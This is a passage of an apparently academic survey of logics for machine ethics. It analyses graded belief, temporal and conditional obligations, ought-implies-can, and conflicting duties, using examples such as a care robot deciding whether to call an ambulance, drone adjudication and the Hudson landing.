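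Counting agents also gives too much weight to the high-altitude drone. It believes the benefit is too small because nobody is inside, whereas the repaired drone believes this because civilians are inside. The repaired drone's report shows that the high-altitude drone's report was wrong. If the high-altitude drone were not counted, there would be one agent on each side at t4 and the strength would be only 1.

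Bringsjord and colleagues respond to an objection based on Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved, roughly, that no method of combining several people's rankings into one group ranking meets a few reasonable conditions unless one person is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Christian List and Franz Dietrich proved similar results about combining judgements of true and false. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that their agents supply arguments as well as preferences or verdicts, and that the adjudicator can reject a report if another agent has a stronger argument. They also call the adjudicator a "benevolent dictator". Their reply is weakened by their own example, in which the strengths depend on how many agents hold a belief, not on how good their arguments are.

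They consider several other objections. One is that morality requires emotion or consciousness. They reply that logic can capture the structure of both, even if machines have neither. A critic might also say that perception is the hard part, and that their system starts only after something has turned sense data into formulae. They accept this, and say they took liberties with perception to present the reasoning.

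The 2024 version of the scenario, in which the adjudicator has to say whether there is a threat, treats perception more carefully. The high-altitude drone's failure to see people no longer counts as evidence that nobody is there, so the strength is 0. It stays at 0 when a dust storm blocks the low-altitude drone's view. The radar then raises it to 1, and it falls to −2 ("unlikely") when the dust clears and the low-altitude drone sees a car engine.

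To get these numbers, the adjudicator multiplies the strength of each observer's perception by a weight, ½ for the low-altitude drone and ¼ for the others, and takes the highest result. The radar's perception of a threat and the low-altitude drone's perception that there is no threat both have strength 4, but the radar's becomes 1 and the drone's becomes 2, so the drone's prevails. Weighting the agents is better than counting them, but it treats the levels as measured quantities. Half of "evident" is "likely" only because of how the levels are numbered, and half of 3 is not a level. Bringsjord and colleagues insist that the levels are not numbers in the way probabilities are.

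### Landing on the Hudson

The Rensselaer group has also used graded belief to reconstruct a real emergency. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit birds shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, was offered a runway at Teterboro, a nearby airport. He answered, "We can't do it…. We're going to be in the Hudson" (Sutherland, *The Wiki Man*, 2012). He landed in the Hudson River and saved all 155 people on board (Grainger College of Engineering, *Illinois Researchers Creating Advanced Autopilot to Mimic the "Sully Factor"*, 2020).

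The reconstruction starts with an obligation to land safely and a set of beliefs that may contradict one another, then searches for the actions most likely to fulfil the obligation. One program weighs the arguments about where the aircraft can land, and a planner called Spectra searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Such a system could use the 2024 rules to select the river. The strengths here are partly invented for illustration. Because of the controller's offer, the agent believes at strength 1 that it can land at Teterboro. It perceives its height, its speed and the loss of thrust at strength 4, and believes at strength 3 that an aircraft in this state cannot glide that far. The weakest of these premises has strength 3, so the agent believes at strength 3 that it cannot reach Teterboro. This defeats the belief at strength 1. If the agent also believes at strength 2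 that it can reach the river and that people would survive the landing, a plan to land there has the best chance of fulfilling the obligation.

Most of the difficulty lies in what the system must be given before it starts. A planner of this type needs a description of the situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions, with their conditions and effects. It cannot choose the river unless its description allows an aircraft to land on water. The group has left open what kind of creativity it takes to treat the Hudson as a landing area. The reasoner must also be told how far the aircraft can glide and how strongly to believe this. In their 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that what their AI knows appears "as if by magic". They reply that they plan to connect their systems to existing stores of knowledge, and that automated reasoning might produce new knowledge from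 what an agent perceives.

The available options also changed within seconds. The aircraft could have reached a runway at LaGuardia only if it had begun its approach within about sixteen seconds of hitting the birds, so a belief that it could return was true at first but soon became false. Because graded beliefs persist by default, the agent needs to keep checking whether the aircraft can still reach LaGuardia.

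### If the fall sensor is working

An agent can state what a belief depends on instead of grading the belief. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot describe a system by the states that each of its agents or components can be in. An agent's local state contains all the information it has, and a global state combines all the agents' local states with the state of the environment. They divide each agent's local states into green states, in which the agent is working as it should, and red states, in which it is not.

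Their operator O is attached to an agent, and Oφ means that φ holds in every global state in which that agent is working correctly. They say this is not quite obligation, although its logic is close to standard deontic logic. They define knowledge in the usual way, with global states as the possible worlds, and then combine the two. An agent knows φ *on the assumption that a component is working* if φ holds in every global state that is compatible with the agent's local state and in which the component is working correctly (is in a "green" state).

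Suppose the care robot receives a signal from a fall sensor that the resident wears. A working sensor sends a signal if and only if she has fallen, while a faulty one may send a signal at any time. The signal is compatible with three situations:

| Has she fallen? | Sensor | Does the robot know that she has fallen? | Does it know this assuming that the sensor works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Working | No | Yes |
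| Yes | Faulty | No | Yes |
| No | Faulty | No | Yes |

The robot does not know that she has fallen, because it cannot rule out the last situation. But in all three situations, it knows that if the sensor is working, she has fallen. Unlike knowledge, the conclusion that she has fallen can be wrong, but only if the sensor is faulty.

Now suppose that a camera shows her standing, and that a working camera always shows what is there. The robot knows that she has fallen if the sensor is working, and that she has not if the camera is working. These two conditionals are consistent, and the robot can infer from them that at least one device is faulty. The Rensselaer group's graded beliefs include no such record of what they depend on, which is why a belief in a fall could lead, in two steps, to a belief in a fire.

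The robot still has to decide what to do. Lomuscio and Sergot's logic can identify the conflict but not which device is more likely to be faulty, whereas strengths could at least rank the two. A designer could use both by recording which devices each belief depends on and giving each device a strength. If the robot then learns that the sensor's battery is flat, it can withdraw every belief that depends on the sensor and keep the rest.

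### A weak report of a grave danger

Adjudication selects the better-supported belief, which is not always the one to act on. Suppose a neighbour tells the robot that she smells gas in the resident's flat, but the robot's own gas detector shows nothing. Under the 2024 rules, the neighbour's report has strength 1 and the detector's reading has strength 4, so the robot concludes that there is no gas. If it acts only on that conclusion, it does nothing. Most people would open a window and ask someone to check, since this takes little effort and an explosion could kill everyone in the building.

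*Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of an AI textbook, makes this point with seat belts. An agent that assumes it will not have an accident does not wear one, and an agent that assumes it will have an accident stays at home. Neither wears a seat belt, although wearing one is the sensible choice for someone who thinks that an accident is unlikely but possible. Similarly, a robot that assumes there is gas evacuates the building, and a robot that assumes there is none does nothing, but neither asks someone to check.

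Keeping the strength of the losing belief helps, but does not settle the choice. Suppose that missing a real collapse is five times as bad as calling an ambulance for nothing. The robot should then call if the probability of a collapse is above one in six. If it records a collapse only as "unlikely", the probability could be 10%, at which it should not call, or 20%, at which it should. A scale with more levels would make this ambiguity less common, but the robot would still need to know which probabilities each level covers.

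The hospital example has the same limitation. Stakes do matter under the doctrine of double effect, but the adjudicator first uses each report to decide whether the benefit is large enough, then assigns a strength to the answer. It never weighs the chance that civilians are inside against how many would die, so one civilian has the same effect on its advice as two hundred.

Designers can partly solve this by setting a separate threshold for each danger. The robot might call an ambulance about a collapse at strength −2 or above, but report a dripping tap only at strength 2 or above. This is reasonable for a short list of familiar emergencies, and it resembles the routines that Sorell describes. But designers have to choose the thresholds by judging how bad each mistake would be and roughly what probability each strength represents, because the strengths alone don't determine them. Separate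 thresholds also don't determine which danger the robot should respond to when it can respond to only one, for example when it faces a likely small fire and an unlikely gas leak.

Other systems use numerical probabilities from the start. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that is given the probability of each result of each action, and tests it on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The planner can weigh likelihood and stakes together, but somebody has to supply the probabilities.

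Another option lies between levels and exact probabilities. *Epistemic Logic of Likelihood and Belief* develops a logic in which an agent can compare how likely two events are without giving either a number. If one of the events is a draw from a lottery, such comparisons can be as precise as the decision requires. For example, if the robot should call whenever the probability of a collapse is above 1%, it only needs to judge whether a collapse is more likely than drawing one particular ticket out of a hundred.

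## When does an emergency duty begin, fall due and lapse?

Even after the care robot has enough evidence to act, its duty to call an ambulance can change from minute to minute. The duty begins at 10:00, when the robot comes to believe that the resident has collapsed, and continues at 10:01, when nothing new has happened. The deadline for calling is 10:02. If the robot misses it, it should presumably still call at 10:03, because a late ambulance may save the resident. The duty can also end without a call, for example if a doctor from next door is already treating her, she shouts that she is fine, or the robot's phone fails.

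A logic for this duty has to distinguish a breached duty from a finished one. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), which describes how to check a knowledge base for compliance with rules, labels an obligation *violated* if its deadline has passed without the act, and *expired* if it is no longer enforceable. At 10:03 the robot's duty should be violated but not expired.

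### Writing "by 10:02"

DCEC specifies an obligation's deadline as a fixed time, so a robot that calls a minute early does not fulfil its obligation.

Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, express a fixed deadline by repeating an operator X, which means "at the next moment". If moments are a minute apart and c means that the robot calls, XXc at 10:00 means that it calls at 10:02. The formula O_r(c ∨ Xc ∨ XXc), which seems a natural way to say that the robot ought to see to it that it calls now, in one minute or in two, requires it to call at once. In Rong and Ding's models, at least one of an agent's available acts is always allowed, and O_rφ is true if φ holds in every history that an allowed act leaves open. A robot that waits at 10:00 remains free not to call later, so waiting leaves open some histories without a call and cannot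 be allowed if the duty holds.

Moving the time outside the obligation solves this. If *m* means that the robot has already made the call, and [r] means "the robot sees to it that", then XX(¬m → O_r[r]c) gives the robot a duty to call at 10:02 if it has not already called. The robot has no duty at 10:00 or 10:01, which is fine for paying a bill but odd in an emergency, when every minute matters.

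The deadline can also be a condition instead of a clock time. *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) takes this approach, and a companion paper, *Meeting the Deadline* (Dignum, Broersen and colleagues), gives two definitions. They write O_a(ρ ≤ δ) for "agent *a* ought to achieve ρ before δ" and use the atom Viol(*a*) for "*a* is in violation". For the robot, ρ is "someone has called an ambulance" and δ is "it is 10:02 or later".

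- On the simple definition, O_a(ρ ≤ δ) is true if, in every possible future, *a* is in violation whenever δ holds and *a* has not achieved ρ beforehand.
- On the causal definition, δ must come about in every possible future, with no violation before it. If *a* achieves ρ before δ, it is never in violation afterwards. If not, it is in violation from δ onwards, for ever.

The simple definition turns anything an agent is certain to do into a duty. If the robot is certain to return to its charger before 10:02, it has a duty to return. Dignum and colleagues introduced the causal definition to fix this, but it only partly succeeds. Under the causal definition, a robot that is certain to return and certain never to be in violation still has a duty to return.

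The causal definition also fits many emergencies poorly, because it requires the deadline to arrive whatever the agent does. In an emergency, the deadline is often a harm that the required act is meant to prevent. Suppose the robot ought to call before the resident bleeds to death. If the call would save her, there is a future in which she never bleeds to death, so under the causal definition the robot has no such duty. The simple definition allows deadlines that the required act would prevent.

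Giving each agent only one violation atom causes another problem. On the causal definition, a robot that calls in time is never in violation again, so the definition rules out its later missing a separate deadline at 10:05. Dignum and colleagues suggest giving each obligation its own identifier, but add that this could hide real conflicts, such as the one between a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying for conferences.

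The two definitions also differ when the agent acts late. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is useless after the deadline, with a traffic fine, which the driver still has to pay. A call for an ambulance is more like the fine. On the simple definition, the robot still ought to call at 10:03, and each minute without a call is another violation. On the causal definition, a late call makes no difference.

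Whether someone else can meet the deadline is a separate choice. Both definitions require the agent to achieve the result itself, so the robot is in violation at 10:02 even if a neighbour called at 10:01. This makes sense for personal promises. If you promised to write an introduction and a co-author got tired of waiting and wrote it, you arguably haven't done what you ought. In an emergency, though, it seems better to treat the duty as met once the result is achieved, whoever achieves it.

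### Why a duty needs help to last

DCEC has no rule that carries obligations forward in time, so a duty at 10:00 does not imply a duty at 10:01. Fluents do persist until an event ends them, and beliefs persist automatically. At 10:01 the robot therefore still believes that it had a duty *at 10:00*, but to form an intention at 10:01 it needs a duty at 10:01, which somebody has to supply as a new premise.

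This is a version of the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. The formulas with X and with δ avoid it because they already refer to the future. If it is true at 10:00 that the robot will have a duty in two minutes, then it is true at 10:01 that the robot will have one in a minute. But these formulas do not allow a duty to be cancelled. If the resident shouts at 10:01 that she is fine and the robot then has no duty at 10:02, the 10:00 statement was false. Designers could write this exception into the formula in advance, but they would have to do the same for the doctor next door and every other exception.

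*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) treats obligation as a state that actions can start and end. In the situation calculus, a situation is a sequence of actions, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing *a* in *s*. Oblg(φ, s) is true if φ holds in every situation that is "deontically accessible" from *s*, much as in standard deontic logic. An obligation-producing action creates a duty for the agent that performs it. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it again. Locking it ends that duty and creates another, to notify the manager.

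If the robot's act of registering the thud produces the duty to call, the duty is Oblg(called, do(hear(10:00), S₀)), where S₀ is the initial situation. Kalala and colleagues state a theorem with three parts, which for the robot are as follows:

- Creation: after the robot registers the thud, *called* is obligatory.
- Stoppage: if *called* is obligatory and the next action makes it true, it stops being obligatory.
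- Persistence: if *called* is obligatory and the next action does not make it true, it remains obligatory.

The third part solves the problem of 10:01, but it is too strong for a false alarm. The resident's shout does not make *called* true, so the robot still has a duty to call afterwards, which only a call can end. A neighbour's call would also end it, since *called* does not record who made the call. The duty has no due time, and Kalala and colleagues leave violations to future work, so the robot could wait for ever without breaching it.

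The proof of the second part has a worse consequence, because it ends the duty by making *called* false in every accessible situation. By the definition of Oblg, it is then obligatory that nobody has called, although the robot has just done its duty by calling. The accessible situations should include some with a call and some without, so that the duty ends without creating its opposite.

### Persistence by default

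Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, handle both persistence and cancellation with defaults, which are rules that apply unless there is evidence to the contrary. Their logic, DeoTEL, has two negations: ∼p means that p is false, while ¬p means only that there is no evidence for p. Persistence then takes one rule, with □ for "always" and ○ for "at the next moment":

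□(p ∧ ¬○∼p → ○p)

If p is true and nothing shows that it will be false at the next moment, p stays true. The logic accepts only "equilibrium" models, in which the rules support everything that is true, so the robot cannot simply suppose that p has ended.

A similar rule governs duties. Soldà and colleagues introduce an atom Rep_S(α), a "repeater", which makes α true now and carries itself forward to the next moment. It stops after any moment at which a condition in the set S holds, or when another rule cancels it. They use it to define two of their three types of obligation:

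- A punctual obligation, O*l*, requires *l* at once.
- A maintenance obligation, M_δ(l) = Rep_{δ}(O*l*), requires *l* at every moment until δ.
- An achievement obligation, A_δ(l) = Rep_{δ,l}((δ ∨ l) → O*l*), requires *l* at least once by δ.

The robot's duty is an achievement obligation, □(s → A_d(c)), where *d* means "it is 10:02" and *s* means "the robot starts to believe that she has collapsed". The trigger must be the start of the belief, because if it were the belief itself, a robot that called at 10:01 and still believed at 10:02 that she had collapsed would have to call again.

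The repeater carries the duty through 10:00 and 10:01, but O*c* becomes true only when the robot calls or the deadline arrives, so the robot fulfils or violates the duty exactly once. If the deadline were part of what is obligatory, as in O_r(c ∨ Xc ∨ XXc), a duty to call by 10:02 would imply duties to call by 10:03, by 10:04 and so on. Soldà and colleagues point out that we could not then count how many duties an agent had violated.

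But a robot that checks at 10:00 what it ought to do will find no duty to call. For an emergency, Rep_{c}(O*c*) seems better. Under it, the robot has a duty to call at 10:00 and at every later minute until it calls, although each minute of waiting counts as a violation. A designer who wants to allow two minutes could keep the achievement obligation and start this repeater only if the robot misses the deadline. Soldà and colleagues use the same pattern for compensation: someone who breaks quarantine acquires a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month.

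One more rule, □(f → ∼A_d(c)), cancels the duty when *f* is true, where *f* means that the resident has shouted that she is fine. The designers can add rules for other exceptions later without changing the original duty.

| Logic | The duty to call | No call by 10:03 | She shouts at 10:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEC | O(r, 10:00, e, happens(action(r, call), 10:02)) | No later duty follows | Nothing follows about 10:01 |
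| Rong and Ding | XX(¬m → O_r[r]c) | No later duty follows | Duty at 10:02 stands |
| Dignum and colleagues, simple | O_r(ρ ≤ δ) | Duty continues, with a violation | Duty stands |
| Dignum and colleagues, causal | O_r(ρ ≤ δ) | Duty over, with a permanent violation | Duty stands |
| Kalala and colleagues | Oblg(called, do(hear(10:00), S₀)) | Duty continues, with no violation | Duty stands |
| Soldà and colleagues | □(s → A_d(c)) | Duty over, with a violation at 10:02 | Duty ends, given a cancellation rule |

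Of these logics, only DCEC has a belief operator. The others have to treat "the robot believes that she has collapsed" as a single atom, and something outside the logic has to determine when that atom is true.

Defaults also allow temporary exceptions. In an example by Soldà and colleagues, someone who tests positive for a disease must stay in quarantine until they test negative, unless they have explicit permission to leave. An emergency gives them that permission until it is over. The duty to quarantine then applies again, without any rule to restart it.

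The main test case for DeoTEL adds deadlines to Chisholm's example about Jones and his neighbours. Someone who tests positive while in quarantine must report being in quarantine before testing negative, but a person who is breaking quarantine must not report being in it. Someone who postpones the report and then breaks quarantine will therefore have, at the deadline, both a duty to report and a duty not to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. DeoTEL weakens axiom D so that both duties can hold once it is settled whether the person reports, because one of them has then been violated.

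### Keeping track of the reason

A repeater does not record why a duty exists. Suppose the robot ought to call an ambulance both because of the thud and because a visitor in the hall has chest pains. If the resident then shouts that she is fine, a rule that cancels A_d(c) removes the duty to call, even though the visitor still needs an ambulance.

*A temporal logic of epistemic and normative justifications* (Ghari 2021) attaches a reason to each piece of knowledge and each obligation. [t]_i φ means that *t* is agent *i*'s justification for φ, and [t]^O_i φ means that *t* is a reason why φ is obligatory for *i*. The robot's two duties are [thud]^O_r c and [visitor]^O_r c, and one can end while the other continues. The logic also has operators for past and future. The formula ([thud]^O_r c) W [shout]_r f, where W is "unless or until", means that the thud gives the robot a duty to call unless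 or until it learns from the shout that she is fine.

The persistence formula [t]^O_i φ → ○[t]^O_i φ means that if *t* is a reason now, it will still be one at the next moment. It is not an axiom of this logic, so designers can choose which reasons it applies to.

Reasons for knowledge can be combined. If *t* justifies "if there is such a thud, she has collapsed" and *s* justifies "there was such a thud", then *t*·*s* justifies "she has collapsed". A robot that discovers a fault in its microphone could use these labels to find every conclusion that depends on the microphone. But Ghari's logic has an axiom that anything an agent has a justification for is true. In the variant with the dropped box, she has not collapsed, so the robot has no justification for believing that she has, however convincing the thud was. Recording the reasons for false beliefs would require removing this axiom.

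Ghari applies the logic to an ancient puzzle about when a duty begins. Protagoras taught Euathlus law, and Euathlus agreed to pay once he had won his first case. He took no cases, so Protagoras sued him. Protagoras argued that Euathlus would have to pay either way, under the verdict if he lost or under the contract if he won. Euathlus argued that he would not have to pay either way, because the verdict would release him if he won and the contract would release him if he lost. The two arguments produce a contradiction if the logic has only a single "ought". Attaching a reason to each "ought" avoids this, because a duty to pay under the contract is compatible with having no duty to pay under the verdict.

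Ghari accepts Leibniz's solution. When Protagoras sues, Euathlus has not yet won a case, so the judge should find for Euathlus. That verdict is his first win, so his duty to pay under the contract begins. If he does not pay, Protagoras can sue again and win.

### When the robot can no longer help

Suppose the robot carries on vacuuming at 10:00, and this drains its battery so far that its phone is certain not to work from 10:01. The principle that "ought implies can" suggests that the robot then no longer has a duty to get help, but philosophers have understood "can" in many ways. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) formalises ten of them. In the table, *h* means that the resident gets help, ◇ means "it is still possible that", and O is the robot's obligation. Under each reading, the robot can have a duty to bring about *h* only if that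 reading's condition holds.

| Reading of "can" | Condition | Nobody can help her now | Only a neighbour can | She already has help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | ¬O¬h | Can continue | Can continue | Can continue |
| Actual possibility | ◇h | Ends | Can continue | Can continue |
| Ability | ◇[r]h | Ends | Ends | Can continue |
| Violability | ◇¬h | Can continue | Can continue | Ends |
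| Refrainability | ◇[r]¬[r]h | Can continue | Can continue | Ends |
| Opportunity | ◇h ∧ ◇¬h | Ends | Can continue | Ends |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[r]h ∧ ◇h ∧ ◇¬h | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Control | ◇[r]h ∧ ◇[r]¬h | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Ideally possible | O◇h | Can continue | Can continue | Can continue |
| Ideally able | O◇[r]h | Can continue | Can continue | Can continue |

When nobody can help, the duty ends under five readings and can continue under five others. The last two, which van Berkel and Lyon connect with Hintikka, require only that the agent *ought* to be able to do its duty. A robot with a flat battery can meet this condition, because it ought to have had a working phone.

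Accepting one reading can commit us to others. The weakest of van Berkel and Lyon's logics that supports the ability reading also supports logical and actual possibility. Horty's stit logic includes the ability reading, and so does Rong and Ding's, because at least one available act is always allowed and each allowed act guarantees whatever the agent ought to bring about. In both, the robot's duty disappears at 10:01. The ability reading has a weakness, shown in the final column. Once the resident has help, every act of the robot trivially "sees to it" that she has help, so the duty can continue even though the robot has nothing left to do. The combined reading ends the duty in all three cases. Van Berkel and Lyon say that Vranas and von Wright appear to endorse some form of it.

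None of the ten conditions refers to the past, because van Berkel and Lyon leave time out of their logic. The logic therefore treats a robot that drained its own battery the same as one whose phone was destroyed by lightning. If the duty ends in both cases, an agent can escape a duty by making it impossible to fulfil. If it continues in both cases, each robot has a duty that cannot guide it, and even the blameless one is in breach. Both definitions by Dignum and colleagues have this second result, since they allow an agent to have a duty to achieve the impossible, which it is certain to violate at the deadline.

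It seems better to let the duty end but record a breach at the moment the robot gave up its last chance to fulfil it. Rong and Ding's language can express this. Let D stand for c ∨ Xc ∨ XXc, "the robot calls by 10:02". At 10:00 the formula ◇[r]D ∧ [r]¬D is true of the robot that vacuums, because it could have ensured a call and instead ensured that there would be none. The formula is false of the robot whose phone lightning destroyed, because waiting did not by itself rule out a later call. But it is also false of a robot that keeps vacuuming when its battery will *probably* fail. To count that as a breach, the logic needs the probabilities used in the doxastic ought, under which the robot ought to call at once if waiting makes a call too unlikely.

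## What happens when an emergency duty conflicts with another duty?

The care robot's duty to call an ambulance may conflict with the resident's instruction not to contact outsiders without her consent. W. D. Ross gave a similar example in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). If he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, he would think himself justified in breaking the promise to help the victims of an accident. On Ross's view, the promise and the accident each give him a *prima facie* duty. *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties*, a set of lecture slides, defines an act as prima facie wrong if it has at least one wrong-making feature, and distinguishes this from being wrong all things considered. Breaking the promise is prima facie wrong but not wrong all things considered. Ross also held that he would owe it to his friend to make up for the broken promise.

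### A promise and a car accident

*How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) models a similar case in a dynamic logic, which has operators for events that change the facts or what agents know. Driss has promised a friend that he will be on time for a party. On the way he sees a car accident, and he now ought to call an ambulance and help, even if this makes him late.

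They write ⊙_i(φ|ψ) for "if agent i knows that ψ, it ought to be that φ". This is true if φ holds in all the best ψ-situations among those that i cannot rule out. A list of formulas, which stays the same throughout the story, determines which situations are better. Let *a* mean that there is an accident, *k* that Driss keeps his promise and *s* that he saves the people in the car. The list, from best to worst, is:

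1. ¬a ∧ k: there is no accident and he keeps his promise.
2. ¬a: there is no accident.
3. ¬a ∨ s: if there is an accident, he saves the people.

The worst situations are those in which none of these is true. The accident is an event that can happen only where *a* is false, and it makes *a* true. Suppose there are four situations beforehand, all without an accident.

| Situation | Rank before the accident | Rank after it |
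|---|---|---|
| He keeps his promise and saves the people | 1 | 3 |
| He keeps his promise and does not save them | 1 | Worst |
| He breaks his promise and saves them | 2 | 3 |
| He breaks his promise and does not save them | 2 | Worst |

Before the accident, Driss keeps his promise in both of the best situations, so he ought to keep it. Afterwards, he saves the people in both of the best situations, so he ought to save them and no longer has a duty to keep his promise. His duty changed because the facts changed, not because he had been mistaken about anything. A default obligation, by contrast, can disappear because the agent learns that it was mistaken.

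The table shows a weakness in the ranking. After the accident, keeping the promise makes no difference to how good a situation is, so Driss would have no duty to keep it even if he could help and still reach the party on time. Adding one formula between the second and third fixes this: ¬a ∨ (s ∧ k), "if there is an accident, he saves the people and keeps his promise". He then ought to do both if he can, and otherwise ought to save the people.

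### Which duties survive more information?

Grossi and colleagues use the same logic to define several kinds of obligation. For the care robot, let the best situations be those in which the resident is well and the robot does not call, followed by those in which she is well but it calls, and then those in which she has collapsed and it calls. Suppose she has in fact collapsed, but the robot has heard only a thud, cannot rule out a dropped box, and has not called.

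| Obligation | When it holds | The robot's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | φ holds in all the best situations the agent cannot rule out | Not to call |
| Prima facie | φ would become an absolute obligation if the agent learned some fact that is already true | To call, and also not to call |
| All-things-considered | φ would become an absolute obligation if the agent learned all the facts so far | To call |
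| Safe | φ is already true, and improving on a φ-situation, or equalling it, never makes φ false | Neither |

(The robot has a prima facie duty not to call because "learning" that there was a thud, which it already knows, changes nothing.)

The robot's absolute duty not to call is absurd. It arises from the same fault as in Hansson's semantics, since the best situation the robot cannot rule out is one in which she is well. If the robot sees her on the floor, it can rule out such situations and ought to call.

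The definition of a prima facie obligation also differs from Ross's. Once Driss has seen the accident, no further fact he could learn would restore his duty to keep his promise, so under this definition he no longer has even a prima facie duty to keep it, whereas for Ross he still does. Grossi and colleagues also apply the definition inconsistently. In their main example, a president does not know that her country's land has been invaded. She has a prima facie obligation to send the army because she would have an absolute one if she learned of the invasion. They add that she has a prima facie obligation to send both the army and the navy, which would take effect if she learned that land and sea had both been invaded. But the sea has not been invaded, and the definition counts only true facts.

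A safe obligation is meant to be one that no true information can defeat, but the definition also requires the agent to be fulfilling it already. A robot that knows someone has collapsed but carries on vacuuming therefore has no safe obligation to call for help, although nothing it could learn would excuse its failure to do so. Dropping this requirement would allow an agent to breach a safe obligation. The president's safe obligation is to protect her civilians, which she does in all eight situations in the model.

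### How bad is each mistake?

Grossi and colleagues only put the situations in order. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which gives each situation a number for its desirability and applies obligations directly to acts. For each available act, the agent averages the values of the situations that the act would leave open, weighted equally. The formula O_i(U, α|φ), where U is the set of acts that agent i can choose between, is true if i can do α, φ holds after α, and no other act in U has a higher average.

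In Cignarale's example, which resembles the allergy case of Pacuit and colleagues, Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first works almost every time, but never if the patient is allergic to it. The second works 40% of the time, whether or not he has the allergy. The patient is allergic, but only Alice's colleague Bethany knows this.

| | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
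| Alice does not know about the allergy | (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 | 40 |
| Alice knows about it | 0 | 40 |

Without the information, Alice ought to give the first drug, which will fail. If Bethany tells her, Alice ought to give the second. Bethany ought to tell her because this raises the chance that the treatment works from 0 to 40%. This duty depends on the numbers. If the second drug worked 60% of the time, Alice ought to give it even without the information, and telling her would make no difference.

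The formal definition does not quite support this reasoning, because it compares Bethany's two acts before Alice has chosen a drug. Whether Bethany speaks or stays silent, she considers it possible that Alice will give either drug, so each act scores 20, the average of 0 and 40. In this logic an agent ought to do each of the acts that tie for best, so Bethany ought to tell Alice and also ought to stay silent. Cignarale's formula for her duty favours telling only because it also requires Alice to end up knowing about the allergy. Comparing the acts by what Alice would do next would give 40 for telling and 0 for silence.

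One of the printed axioms has worse consequences. Under this axiom, O_i(U, α|¬φ) holds exactly when i can do α and O_i(U, α|φ) is false. But O_i(U, α|φ) can be false because α is not the best act, and then O_i(U, α|¬φ) should be false too. If we let φ be a contradiction, ¬φ is trivially true, and the axiom implies that an agent ought to do everything it can do. In the miners puzzle, the rescuers would have a duty to block shaft A, a duty to block shaft B and a duty to block neither. Adding "and α is one of the best acts" to the axiom repairs it.

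The logic can give the care robot a duty to call even when it doesn't know there has been a collapse, provided that missing one is bad enough. But the logic weights all possibilities equally, so the answer depends on how the designer divides them up. On the values used earlier, calling is always worth 1, and not calling is worth 2 if she is well and 0 if she has collapsed. If the possibilities are a collapse and a dropped box, both acts average 1, so the robot both ought to call and ought not to call. If the designer adds a dropped book as a separate possibility, not calling averages 4/3, so the robot ought not to call, even though the thud is just as alarming. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would solve this problem.

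### Did the instruction ever cover a collapse?

All of these logics can let the robot's emergency duty prevail over the resident's instruction, but there are two explanations for this. The instruction might apply to emergencies and be outweighed, or it might never have applied to them, because the resident may have been thinking only of salespeople and curious neighbours when she gave it.

The two explanations give different results when the robot can help without contacting an outsider. Suppose her son, a paramedic, is asleep in the spare room. If the instruction still has some weight, the robot ought to wake him instead of calling an ambulance, other things being equal. If it never covered emergencies, the robot may do either. We can express the first explanation by ranking help without outsiders above help from outsiders, even when she has collapsed, and the second by ranking them equally.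 By this test, the original ranking for Driss represents a promise that never covered accidents, although Grossi and colleagues describe the promise as overridden.

The two explanations also imply different duties after the call. If the robot overrode her instruction, it ought to tell her that it called and disclose no more about her than the ambulance crew needs to know. If the instruction did not cover the call, the robot has nothing to make up for.

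Designers who choose the second explanation have to list the exceptions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which presents a logic for testing whether everyone could act on a given reason, raises this problem for rules against harm. Under other approaches, such a rule either forbids surgery or needs an exception for it. Weighing the instruction instead avoids a list of exceptions, but designers then need to know how much weight it has. She may even have meant to refuse an ambulance if she collapsed, as some people with a terminal illness do. Logic can't determine what she meant, so somebody should ask her when she gives the instruction.

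If she does add "unless I fall" the next morning, she changes the rule rather than the facts. Van Benthem and Liu, in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change*, study both learning new facts and accepting new laws as ways in which obligations change. In the logic of Grossi and colleagues, only the facts and what agents know can change, because the list of formulas is fixed. The distinction matters for a robot that has just overridden an instruction, because the instruction should apply again unchanged once the emergency is over.

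### Leaving one rescue for another

The assigned duty may itself be an emergency duty. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle that has orders to fetch one victim but may meet others on the way. They ran five designs on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map had five victims, who could be saved only if the vehicle reached them within 45 time units, and several hazard zones, which a rule forbade the vehicle to enter. The vehicle could carry two people.

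The "utilitarian-deontic" and "dutiful" agents both obey the rule about hazards and stop for victims other than the one assigned to them. The utilitarian-deontic agent stops whenever picking up a nearby victim would raise its utility score. The dutiful agent also checks that it can still reach its assigned victim in time, and makes at most one extra stop. When crossing a hazard took no extra time, the dutiful agent completed its assigned rescue in 81.1% of runs and saved 1.540 people on average, compared with 50.7% and 1.361 for the utilitarian-deontic agent.

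Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate part of moral decision-making. That may be true, but their experiment doesn't show that keeping to an assigned task saves lives. The utilitarian-deontic agent compares its present score with its score just after the pick-up, so it doesn't count the assigned victim who will die because of the delay. The dutiful agent's check makes it look further ahead, but an agent that compared whole plans by the number of people saved would also count that death.

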